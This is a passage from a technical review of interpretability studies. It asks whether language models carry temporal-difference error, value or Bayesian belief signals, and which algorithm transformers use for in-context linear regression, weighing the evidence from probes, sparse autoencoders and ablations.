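In another task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents as they learned to reach a goal in a 5-by-5 grid. The agents gained a point for reaching the goal and lost a point for every other move. Llama's predictions improved as it read more moves and were worse when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones, so Llama was using the rewards.

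The last task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 words, each linked to four others and grouped in three clusters, and predicted the next word. After about 100 steps, it was right nearly 25 per cent of the time, the best possible result when four words are equally likely. TD learning can work here by predicting visits instead of rewards. It builds a table called the successor representation, in which M(s, j) is the number of visits to word j expected from word s onwards, with later visits discounted. After a step from s to s′, the error for word j is

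δ(j) = 1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)

where the first term is 1 if s is the word j and 0 otherwise.

### A feature that resembles the TD error

Llama has 80 layers. Each layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a list of 8,192 numbers for each token. A single number often mixes several kinds of information, so Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's output. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. Its training penalises reconstruction errors and the total activity of the features, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero.

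They then correlated the features with the TD errors of a Q-learner. In the two-step task, the best match was a feature in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58, so the feature and the TD error share about a third of their variation (0.58² ≈ 0.34). In the word task, the best correlations averaged 0.60 for the TD error and 0.18 for a surprise signal that is larger when the next word is less likely given the transitions so far.

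Two other models, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, had features with similar correlations. But both did worse than Llama on the two-step task, and Q-learning predicted their choices less accurately. If the features belonged to a TD algorithm that produced the choices, their correlations should have been weaker in these models too. The 8-billion-parameter Llama would be a useful comparison, because if it has the same features without learning the task, they probably come from reading about rewards rather than from learning.

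### Choosing the best of many features

The highest of many correlations can be large even if all of them arose by chance. In the two-step task, only a few dozen features per block varied, which makes perhaps 2,400 candidates across the 80 blocks. In a single game of 60 choices, the best of 2,400 independent random features would have a correlation of about 0.43 with the TD error. Across all 100 games, with 6,000 independent observations, the best would have a correlation of only about 0.05. If the correlation of 0.58 covers all the games, selection alone can't explain it.

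But the observations aren't independent. TD errors tend to shrink as a game goes on, so a feature that tracks the number of episodes so far would correlate with them in every game. Demircan and colleagues also averaged the TD error over the last four transitions in this task, and over the whole history in the other two. Consecutive averages of four values share three of them, so this smoothing would give even a series of independent values a correlation of 0.75 from one step to the next. They averaged because Llama can draw on many past episodes at once. But they chose four transitions partly because that gave a good "representational fit", so they tuned the regressor to the activations they were comparing it with.

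Selecting the feature in half of the games and measuring its correlation in the other half would give a fairer estimate. Correlating the feature in each game with TD errors from other games, as in the session permutation test for neurons, would show how much of the correlation comes from trends that all games share.

In the word task, the researchers took the highest correlation separately for each word, then averaged across runs. With 30 independent random features and 400 steps, the highest correlation would be about 0.1. It would be about 0.3 if the features and the signal both had a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next. Averaging over the whole history makes the TD error smoother than the surprise signal, so comparing 0.60 for the TD error with 0.18 for the surprise signal probably favours the TD error. However, step-to-step correlation of this size would not account for all of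 the 0.60.

A feature that only detects a word could also look like part of TD learning. M(s, j) includes the present visit, so it is highest when the current word is j. The transition probability to j is then zero, because no word links to itself. A feature that responds to the word "cake" would therefore match the successor representation's column for "cake" better than the transition probabilities to "cake". Demircan and colleagues found that features matched the successor representation better, with a highest correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.49 for the transition probabilities, and took this as evidence of TD learning.

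### What the ablations removed

To test whether Llama uses these features, the researchers set them to zero. Zeroing the feature in block 34 lowered Llama's scores in the two-step task and made its choices less like a Q-learner's. In the grid task, zeroing four features with correlations of at least 0.75 made Llama worse at predicting the agents' moves. In the word task, zeroing the best feature, in block 64, reduced accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. It also weakened the match between later blocks and the successor representation, although the match with the TD error soon recovered.

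As a control in the two reward tasks, the researchers ablated the feature in the same block that correlated least with the TD error, and this had little effect. Ablating a feature involved replacing the block's output with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, so the control rules out one alternative explanation, that the reconstruction alone caused the damage.

The least-correlated feature is a poor comparison if it is almost inactive, because ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing. Sparse autoencoders can contain many "dead" features that never respond. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces some of them to coordinates of the residual stream with huge, nearly constant activations. A better control would be as active as the TD feature and carry a competing quantity, such as the latest reward or the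 number of episodes so far. If ablating that feature did as much harm, the original result would be evidence that Llama uses information about the game, but not that it uses a TD error.

Setting a feature to zero also may not remove the TD error. TD errors can be negative, but these features' activations can't, because the autoencoder replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a feature's activation is 3 when the TD error is zero, and rises by 1 for each point the error rises. Setting the activation to zero would then correspond to a TD error of −3 at every choice. Researchers often use the feature's average value instead, but this can change the results. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared the two methods in models that score other models' answers, and found that the effects varied more with averages than with zeros.

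The researchers also multiplied the block-34 feature by −10, which weakened the correlations of later features with both action values and TD errors. This would be expected if the model used TD learning, which uses errors to update values. But both quantities depend on reward, so disrupting any information about reward could weaken both correlations.

Ablating the feature only after Llama has learned the task could be more revealing. Once a Q-learner has learned a task with fixed payoffs, its errors are close to zero and its choices no longer depend on them. If the feature carries a TD error, this late ablation should leave Llama's choices unchanged. If the choices get worse, the feature must carry something that they depend on.

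### Why update a value when the history is still there?

TD learning suits an animal that can't remember every past event, because the method needs only the current value estimates and the latest error. But Llama's prompt contains the whole history. Llama is a transformer, like most language models, and its attention mechanism lets it use all earlier tokens when processing each new one. The two-step task has only four paths with fixed payoffs, so Llama could find the best path after seeing each one once.

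A reviewer suggested an algorithm that looks up the most rewarding earlier episode and favours the actions taken in it. Demircan and colleagues found that it predicted Llama's choices less well than Q-learning did. In the small grid, the look-up model and Llama made very similar predictions, so they also tried a 7-by-7 grid with random starting points. There, the look-up model stayed around chance, while Llama learned to predict the moves. They concluded that Llama was "indeed doing TD learning".

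But they had ruled out only one alternative. The prompt gave the coordinates of each position, so Llama could have predicted the moves by computing which direction led to the goal. That method would also work from a random starting point. Each step subtracts a point, so a square's value falls steadily with its distance from the goal. A feature that tracks distance would therefore correlate strongly with the agents' action values.

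A modified two-step task could separate more of the alternatives. Suppose that going left leads to the apple, where both choices pay 6, and going right leads to the orange, where Left pays 9 and Right pays 1. Llama first sees all four paths many times, equally often. The prompt then adds an episode that begins at the orange, in which Left pays nothing. Different algorithms would now make different first choices:

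| Algorithm | Before the extra episode | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Average the totals that followed each first choice | Left | Left |
| Repeat the best earlier episode | Right | Right |
| Q-learning, one update per step | Right | Right |
| Plan ahead using the latest payoffs | Right | Left |

Q-learning still goes right because the extra episode never passes through the first choice, so it doesn't update that choice's value. Looking up the best episode gives the same answers as Q-learning here, but the larger grid already distinguishes them.

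A network can also learn an algorithm that is neither TD learning nor look-up. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer to find rewards in grids and branching mazes after reading a record of another agent's exploration. It performed almost perfectly in new grids after seeing a single reward, and took shortcuts through places missing from the record in over 60 per cent of tests. They found neither standard TD-style learning nor standard planning in the network. It stored partial results in the tokens of its memory and retrieved them when it had to choose an action. The network learned from examples of optimal actions, so Llama may have acquired a different strategy.

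### TD learning across layers

Llama could not easily run Q-learning one update at a time, as a program would. Each update needs the result of the previous one, and while a transformer processes its prompt, each block can pass results only to later blocks. The word task has 400 steps and Llama has 80 blocks, so Llama would have to combine many updates in each block.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a transformer can do this. Their network receives one column of numbers per past transition, containing a description of the state, a discounted description of the next state, and the reward. A last column describes the state whose value the network must estimate. They proved that, with suitable weights, every layer performs this update:

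w(next) = w + (1/n) × C × Σ δᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is the list of numbers describing the state at the start of transition i, and w is a list of weights that turns those numbers into a value. δᵢ is the transition's TD error under the current weights, n is the number of transitions, and C sets the size of the update. Each layer therefore updates w using the entire history at once, and the next layer repeats this with better values.

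Consider a history in which state A leads to B without reward, and B leads to the end with a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9, and C chosen so that each error changes the value by its full size, the layers compute:

| | Error from A to B | Error from B to the end | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

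Each transition has a slot in the network that starts with its reward and holds its TD error after every layer. The error moves backwards from B to A across the layers in a single pass over the history, whereas in an animal this happens over repeated trials.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks to estimate values in thousands of randomly generated tasks. All the weights were free to change, and the same design could have implemented another method, residual gradient, but the weights of three-layer networks converged on the TD solution. TD learning emerged only when the tasks varied enough, and not when the transitions or the descriptions of states were always the same.

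This answers the objection that a network that rereads its history has no use for TD errors, but it is much weaker evidence about Llama. The proof covers a simplified form of attention. Wang and colleagues also used TD learning to train their networks specifically to estimate values, while Llama learned mainly to predict text. Finally, each token in Llama draws only on earlier tokens, whereas in their networks the error for each transition can depend on later transitions too.

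The result also suggests using the error at each layer as the regressor. A step-by-step learner has one error per transition, but in these networks the error for the same transition changes from layer to layer. Researchers could check whether Llama's features follow this sequence, with errors at the reward appearing in earlier blocks than errors at the choices that led to it.

### "Value" and "dopamine" neurons

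Xu and colleagues studied language models solving ordinary problems, mostly in mathematics. They defined the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the model would eventually get the problem right. They used "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the residual stream.

To find value neurons, the researchers trained a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units to predict success from the activations of one of the language model's layers. They used TD learning, so that the probe's predictions at successive tokens agreed with one another and with the final result. This TD learning was part of their method and doesn't show that the language model does any. They then ranked the activation coordinates by the total size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted success about as well with less than 1 per cent of the coordinates, which they called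 value neurons.

They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random problem the model solves gets a higher score than a random one it fails. Before the model had written any of its answer, the value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Question length alone had an AUC of 0.62, and for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, it was the better predictor on both sets of problems. The comparison also slightly favoured the value neurons, because the researchers used the proportion of coordinates that gave the best result. The probe may therefore rely partly on length or something related, such as the number of steps a problem requires.

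To look for dopamine neurons, the researchers divided each answer into paragraphs. At the end of each paragraph, they had the model finish the answer several times and used the proportion of correct results as the value. The TD error was the change in this proportion, with slight discounting. They trained another probe to predict this error from the average activations during the paragraph. Again, a small set of coordinates did about as well as the full set. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual errors averaged 0.28 across layers.

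The researchers kept only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, in both training and testing. With a cut-off of 0.1, the average correlation was 0.15. The cut-off also makes it harder to distinguish a prediction error from the quality of the latest step. A correct step should produce a large error if success was in doubt, but almost none if the model was already nearly certain to succeed. The cut-off removes these expected good steps, which are equivalent to a fully predicted reward.

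Both probes can be useful without showing how the model works. Xu and colleagues generated four candidates for each step and kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems averaged 72.3 per cent across three models, compared with 66.1 per cent when they chose at random. The improvement shows that the activations contain information about which steps are promising, but the researchers supplied the procedure that used this information to choose steps.

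### Zeroing one coordinate in a hundred

In the ablations, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a single layer to zero and gave the model mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent over the four layers tested, and to 1.2 per cent in one of them. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates left accuracy at 74.6 per cent.

They also ablated coordinates that a similar probe had selected for predicting the next token. Accuracy rose slightly, to 76.4 per cent, even though the model generates its answers by predicting the next token. A coordinate's importance to a probe is evidently a poor guide to its importance to the model.

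To test whether the effect was specific to reward, the researchers ablated value neurons in layer 2 and compared accuracy on several kinds of question. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 37.0 per cent. It rose from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one test of factual recall and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on another. The researchers suggested that the neurons might be specifically related to reward.

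But the tasks also differ in answer length. Suppose the ablation has nothing to do with reward and causes the model to fail at an average of one token in 420. A 300-token solution would be unaffected 49 per cent of the time, which would reduce accuracy from 75.2 to about 37 per cent. A five-token factual answer would be unaffected 99 per cent of the time. A long task that requires little reasoning, such as copying a text, would help test this explanation.

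Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and point out that the selected neurons may overlap with coordinates that have very large activations. Suppose that one coordinate is always about 1,000, while 3,600 others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a constant overall size before using it, so setting the large coordinate to zero would make all the others almost 17 times larger. This ablation could severely disrupt the model's answers even if the large coordinate never varied and so carried no information about value.

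The researchers partly tested this explanation in layer 2 by ablating coordinates chosen for their unusually large activations. Accuracy was 76.0 per cent after this ablation and 65.8 per cent after the most harmful of four such controls, which is evidence against the explanation for that layer. But the damage was worst in layer 5, where accuracy fell to 1.2 per cent. Replacing each coordinate there with its average would preserve any large constant and remove only the variation that could carry value.

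Xu and colleagues also found that the positions of value neurons overlapped far more than expected by chance, both across sets of problems and between a base model and further-trained versions of it. A stable system for representing value would produce this overlap, but so could large activations that stay in the same coordinates.

### Control tasks for probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the practice of checking probes against random labels. To test a probe that identifies parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might always be labeled an adjective. They then trained a second probe of the same design to predict these labels. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's. Linear probes, which only compute weighted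 sums, identified parts of speech about as accurately as probes with a hidden layer but were more selective.

The check assumes that a network's activations don't help predict random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, after a different probing method reached 74 per cent accuracy on random labels, about 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. Activations usually reveal which word the network is reading, so a method that is good at extracting that information will do well on both tasks.

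Random labels would do little to test a value probe. Nothing could predict the random label of a new problem, so a probe that detected only the length of the question would still look perfectly selective. For quantities such as the TD error, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) offers a version of this control that shuffles the target values. But shuffling a time series removes its drift, so a slowly changing feature could, by coincidence, fit the real series better than the shuffled one.

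A better control preserves the other signals a probe could be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy it elsewhere. Activations from earlier in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. The control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use position. The real probes' AUC was still 0.26 to 0.28 higher on average.

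For value neurons, researchers could shuffle the success and failure labels among questions of the same length. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels would then predict success as well as length alone allows, so any advantage of the real probe would have to come from something other than length.

### Injecting an error

None of these controls can show that a model uses a signal to update its values. Researchers could test that by injecting an error of known sign and size, much as experimenters do in rats by stimulating dopamine neurons, and comparing the effect with the theory's quantitative prediction.

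In the two-step task, researchers would first measure how the feature's activation changes with the TD error in ordinary games. If it rises by 0.4 for each point of error, adding 2 to the activation once, just after Llama picks Left at the orange, would amount to an extra error of 5 points. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of that action should be 0.5 higher the next time Llama reaches the orange. Because the payoff stays the same, a tenth of the remaining difference should disappear with each further visit, leaving 0.45 and then 0.405. The values of the actions at the apple should not change.

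Other explanations predict different results:

| What the feature carries | Later effect of +5 | Later effect of −5 |
|---|---|---|
| A TD error that updates a stored value | Action's value 0.5 higher | Action's value 0.5 lower |
| A value that Llama recalculates from the text each time | None | None |
| Something unrelated that later blocks need intact | Worse choices | Worse choices |

The researchers would need to read the action's value from Llama's choices, or from a feature they had identified in other games. Otherwise they might only be detecting the injected activity.

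A positive result would not distinguish a TD error from the reward that goes into it, because adding 5 points to the reward also adds 5 to the error. Researchers would still need recordings in which the expectation changes while the reward stays the same. But general damage would not easily explain a lasting change of the right size and sign, and neither would an algorithm that rereads the original payoffs.

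They could try the method first on Wang and colleagues' transformers, whose errors they can locate exactly. In the example with states A and B, adding 0.5 to B's error before the first layer should raise B's value by 0.5 after that layer and A's by 0.45 after the next.

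## Which algorithm a transformer uses for linear regression in its prompt

When a model learns a task from its prompt, as Llama did in the reward games, researchers call it in-context learning. Many have studied it with linear regression, because several known algorithms solve that problem and every intermediate value is easy to calculate.

Each prompt contains pairs of an input x, which is a list of numbers, and an output y, which is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights are new in every prompt, and the model has to predict y for a final x. For example, if the weights are (2, 1), the prompt might pair (1, 0) with 2 and (0, 1) with 1, and the answer for (3, 1) would be 7. Several later studies adopted the version from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), in which each input has 20 numbers and the inputs and weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution.

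### One gradient step and one layer of attention

Gradient descent starts from a guess at the weights, w, and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest:

w(next) = w + s × Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

Here w·xᵢ is the prediction for example i, and s is a step factor. If w starts at zero, every prediction is zero and the first step gives w = s × Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

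w·x = s × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

In an attention layer, each example's token supplies a key and a value, and the token for the new input supplies a query. Linear attention multiplies each value by the product of its key and the query, and adds up the results:

output = Σ valueᵢ × (keyᵢ·query)

(Standard attention first passes the products through the softmax function, which makes them positive and add up to 1.) The two formulas are identical when the key is xᵢ, the value is s × yᵢ and the query is x. For the query (3, 1) and a step factor of 0.5, both give 0.5 × (2 × 3 + 1 × 1) = 3.5.

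In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that the same layer can also replace each yᵢ with the error left by the current regression weights. A second layer that repeats the calculation on these errors takes a second gradient step. In the example, the errors are 1 and 0.5, so the second layer adds 1.75 to the prediction, raising it to 5.25.

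This construction proves that a transformer could run gradient descent, but training might produce something else. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on problems with ten inputs and ten examples. After they corrected for a difference in scale, its weights matched the constructed ones, and a layer with weights halfway between the two sets had the same error. The trained layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent when the inputs were larger than in training. When they applied the layer repeatedly with a reduced step size, the error fell as it does over repeated gradient steps.

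This is much better evidence than a correlation with activity, because it concerns the weights that produce the activity. But a single linear layer can implement few other algorithms. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that such a layer can do no better on this task than one step of gradient descent. "Gradient descent" is also only one way to describe the formula. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* used the average of the products yᵢxᵢ as a simple estimate of the regression weights, and that average is a first gradient step with s equal to one over the number of examples.

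### Rivals that reach the same answer

Deeper networks can implement more algorithms. Most of the candidates summarize the examples with the moment vector m = Σ yᵢxᵢ and a matrix S, whose entries are products of pairs of input entries, summed over the examples. In the table, I is the identity matrix and S⁻¹ is the inverse of S, so multiplying by S⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing by S.

| Algorithm | How it obtains the weights |
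|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Repeats w(next) = w + s(m − Sw) |
| Ridge regression | Computes (S + λI)⁻¹m, where λ penalises large weights |
| Exact Newton step | Computes S⁻¹m |
| Iterative Newton | Repeats M(next) = 2M − MSM to approximate S⁻¹, then computes Mm |

Final answers can't distinguish these algorithms because, with enough noiseless examples, they all end at the same weights (ridge regression does so as λ approaches zero). With fewer examples than weights, many sets of weights fit perfectly, but gradient descent from zero still ends at the set with the smallest norm, as ridge regression does with a tiny λ.

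Their intermediate estimates overlap too. If Iterative Newton starts with M = sI, its first estimate is sm, which is also the result of one gradient step. Each iteration then squares the fraction of the error remaining in each direction. Doubling the number of gradient steps does the same, so Newton's next four estimates match those of gradient descent after 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. A researcher who found one of these estimates inside a network could not tell which algorithm had produced it, but could tell the algorithms apart by how quickly the estimates improve.

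The difference in speed depends on the data. Suppose the true weights are (2, 1), the step factor is 0.5, and the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Gradient descent halves the error in both weights at every step, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) and then (1.5, 0.75). If the second input is instead (0, 0.1), with y equal to 0.1, the first weight's error still halves at every step, but the second weight's error is multiplied by 1 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.995 and takes about 138 steps to halve. A larger step factor doesn't help much, because the first weight's error grows if the factor is above 2, and just below 2 the second weight's error still takes about 34 steps to halve.

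An exact Newton step solves the problem at once. Here m is (2, 0.01) and S has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal, so dividing gives (2, 1). Iterative Newton, starting from M = 0.5I, takes a few iterations to get going:

| Steps or iterations | Second weight's error, gradient descent, input (0, 1) | Gradient descent, input (0, 0.1) | Iterative Newton, input (0, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
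| 4 | 0.063 | 0.980 | 0.923 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.961 | 0.277 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.951 | 0.006 |

The choice of query also affects how large the error looks. After ten gradient steps on the badly scaled data, the prediction for (1, 0.1) is 2.00 instead of the correct 2.1, but the prediction for (1, 1) is 2.05 instead of 3.

### Quantities that every rival needs

The best-known probing evidence comes from Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* They trained standard transformers on prompts of 40 examples and first compared the models' predictions with those of textbook algorithms. With eight input variables and no noise, a 16-layer model's predictions almost matched those of least squares, even when there were too few examples to determine the weights. When they added noise to the outputs, the closest match was ridge regression with λ equal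 to the noise variance divided by the weight variance, the best possible choice for such data.

The closest algorithm also depended on depth. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues then trained probes on a model that solved problems with four inputs. The probes could recover the moment vector m from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, so the model doesn't store these quantities in the linear form that the hand-built constructions use. As a control, they trained another model on prompts that all had the same weights, so it had nothing to learn from the examples. Probes recovered the moments significantly less accurately from that model.

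The control links the moments to learning from the prompt, but not to a particular algorithm. Every method in the first table uses m and ends with the weights, so m should appear first and the weights later whichever method the transformer uses. The two quantities are also hard to tell apart on data like these, because with four normally distributed inputs and 40 examples, each entry of m has a correlation of about 0.94 with the corresponding weight. Badly scaled inputs would help here too, since in the example above m is (2, 0.01) and the weights are (2, 1).

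### Counting steps across layers

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) distinguished the algorithms by how many steps they need. That number depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest scale in S, which is 100 in the badly scaled example. Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ × log(1/ε) to reach an error of ε, whereas Iterative Newton needs roughly log κ + log log(1/ε). Newton's method is called second-order because it uses both the slope of the error and its curvature, which S describes.

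Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention on problems with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples. They froze it and trained a new output layer on each layer's activations to get the best prediction available at that depth. For each layer, they looked for the number of gradient steps and the number of Newton iterations that produced errors most like the transformer's.

Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer matched about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, with some single layers adding hundreds of steps. These trends are the same finding, because the number of gradient steps needed to match Iterative Newton grows exponentially with the number of Newton iterations.

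The researchers repeated the experiment with a condition number of 100. They chose the badly scaled directions at random for every prompt, so the model could not learn one fixed correction during training. Its performance matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had on well-scaled data, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge. A 12-layer network that takes one plain gradient step per layer could not reach this performance.

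The test is less able to show which fast algorithm the transformer uses. The match was also linear for BFGS, which builds its own estimate of the curvature, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They proved that a transformer can run k iterations of Newton in k + 8 layers, but a 12-layer network built that way could run only four iterations, not 21, so training must have found something else. The new output layers are also probes, so the network itself may not compute the answers they extract.

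A model's successive estimates are easier to check when it writes them down. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), transformers output the regression weights instead of an answer to one query. The paper reports that they learn to take several gradient steps this way.

### One computation with two names

Von Oswald and colleagues had already found that plain gradient descent did not describe deeper networks. Their trained networks with two and five linear attention layers generally had lower error than gradient descent with one step per layer. A variant they called GD++ matched the trained networks much better. In GD++, each layer takes a gradient step and also multiplies the inputs by I − γS, which shrinks them most in the directions where they are largest. For the five-layer network, the researchers had to tune γ and the step size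 separately for each layer, and they could no longer average the trained and constructed weights without raising the error.

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, recovered the algorithm from the weights. They trained linear transformers to fill in missing blocks of a matrix, a task that includes linear regression as a special case. They then removed attention heads and rounded the weights as far as they could without hurting performance. One head per layer was enough, and three numbers per layer described nearly all of the remaining weights. They wrote these weights out as an explicit algorithm, which reproduced the transformer's activations at every layer with a mean squared difference below 0.0006.

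The update is the same as GD++, but Lutz and colleagues object to calling it gradient descent. They argue that gradient descent searches for a set of weights, while this network only transforms data. They also prove that the number of steps grows with log κ, as it does for Newton's method. With the constants from their proof, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) start out differing in size by a factor of 10, and five successive layers reduce that factor to 6.7, 4.5, 3.0, 2.1 and 1.5. Once the inputs are about the same size, the remaining error disappears quickly.

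So the dispute between gradient descent and Newton's method is partly about terminology. No experiment on these networks could favour one name over the other, because both refer to the same update. The convergence tests do count strongly against a different claim, that the network takes plain gradient steps.

A transformer could still solve the regression directly. Attention naturally multiplies its inputs, as gradient descent requires, but the exact formula also needs a division. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) nevertheless constructs a linear transformer that approximates the exact solution. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a construction for masked linear attention, in which each token can use only earlier ones.

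### Algorithms that stop working outside the training range

A transformer can also match these algorithms at ordinary precision without running any of them. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained standard transformers with up to 64 layers on problems with 5 unknown weights and 20 examples. At first, adding layers reduced the error faster than adding gradient steps did, as Fu and colleagues had found. But there was little difference between 32 and 64 layers, and the mean squared error stalled at around 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent kept improving until it was almost a million times more accurate.

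They also gave a 12-layer model problems whose outputs were ten times larger than in training. With gradient descent, ridge regression or Newton's method, multiplying every y by 10 multiplies the predictions by 10 and the squared errors by 100. The transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸. This is evidence that the whole network doesn't implement any of these algorithms exactly, though it may have learned an approximation to one of them that works only for numbers like those in its training data.

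Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to multiplication. They proved that a single layer of softmax attention can't square numbers exactly, and found that even eight-layer transformers multiplied imprecisely. Linear attention doesn't have this limitation, and with a special training method it learned to perform individual gradient steps almost as precisely as the computer's arithmetic allowed. Findings from linear transformers may therefore not apply to standard ones.

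### What pretrained language models do

All of these models learned from regression problems, but language models learn mostly from ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that neither hand-built weights nor small, specially trained models show how a language model learns from a prompt.

Some of their objections concern the weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B, whereas LLaMA-7B's real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also builds the number of examples into its weights, although that number varies from prompt to prompt. The sparsity objection is the weaker of the two, because von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices need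 to match, and the matrices for the same computation in different coordinates could have hardly any zeros.

A more direct test is to change the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders and found that its output probabilities varied considerably.

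Some versions of gradient descent do depend on order, because they use one example at a time. Suppose a prompt pairs x = 1 with y = 2 and then x = 1 with y = 0. With a step factor of 0.5, the weight goes from 0 to 1 and then to 0.5. In the opposite order, it stays at 0 and then rises to 1. Shen and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the model with two such methods, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found that in-context learning was still significantly more sensitive to order than fine-tuning was.

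This is good evidence against a simple equivalence, but it doesn't favour any of the other regression algorithms. Ridge regression and Newton's method use only the sums m and S, so their results, like those of gradient descent, don't depend on the order of the examples. A language model might also run an algorithm that doesn't depend on order in some layers while other layers respond to each example's position.

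Shen and colleagues also compared the model's outputs after in-context learning with its outputs after fine-tuning on the same examples. The ten most probable tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between two orderings of the same prompt. They tried fine-tuning the whole model and just one matrix in a single layer, but they could not search every part of the model for a hidden learner. They acknowledge that they may have tested too strong a claim, that the two methods are equivalent for every pretrained transformer and every task. Von Oswald and colleagues had limited their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems, while suggesting that language models might use similar mechanisms.

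A more recent theory allows for the effects of order. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block as a particular change to the weights of the layer after attention. Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time gives a series of such changes, which can be written as gradient descent with a different loss at each step. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the result to later blocks and more realistic architectures, and checked it on linear regression.

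The theorem is not evidence that the model runs gradient descent, because any series of weight changes can be written as gradient steps. For example, a change in a weight from 3 to 5 is one gradient step of size 1 on the loss −2w. Dherin and colleagues make the same point, and add that the hardware never performs the weight updates. The result also holds for a network with random weights and a prompt without any examples, so it would be true whichever algorithm the model used. They do show that for one choice of linear attention weights, the changes become a gradient step on the regression error, but this again shows only what a transformer could do.

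*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) proposes an experiment in which researchers corrupt the examples in a prompt, then restore only the part of the activity that is supposed to carry the model's estimate of the task. The experiment would fail if the correct prediction did not return, or if it also returned when they restored other parts. Success would show that the model uses the estimate, but gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all produce one. To find out which of them a language model resembles, researchers would also have to measure how fast the estimate improves from layer to layer when the inputs are badly scaled.

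## Bayesian belief states inside transformers

A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An ideal Bayesian observer predicts the next symbol from its belief, a probability for each hidden state, which it updates after every symbol. Researchers have trained small transformers to predict such sequences and compared their activations with these beliefs. As with linear regression, they can calculate the hidden variable, here the belief, exactly.

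Consider a process with two hidden states, A and B, which emits either a or b. The symbol a has a probability of 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. An observer who starts with a belief of 0.5 in A and sees an a should revise it to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The process has a 0.9 chance of staying in the same state, so the belief for the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second *a* would then raise it to 0.92. This rise is smaller than the first because the effect of a symbol depends on what the observer already believes.

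### A fractal in the activations

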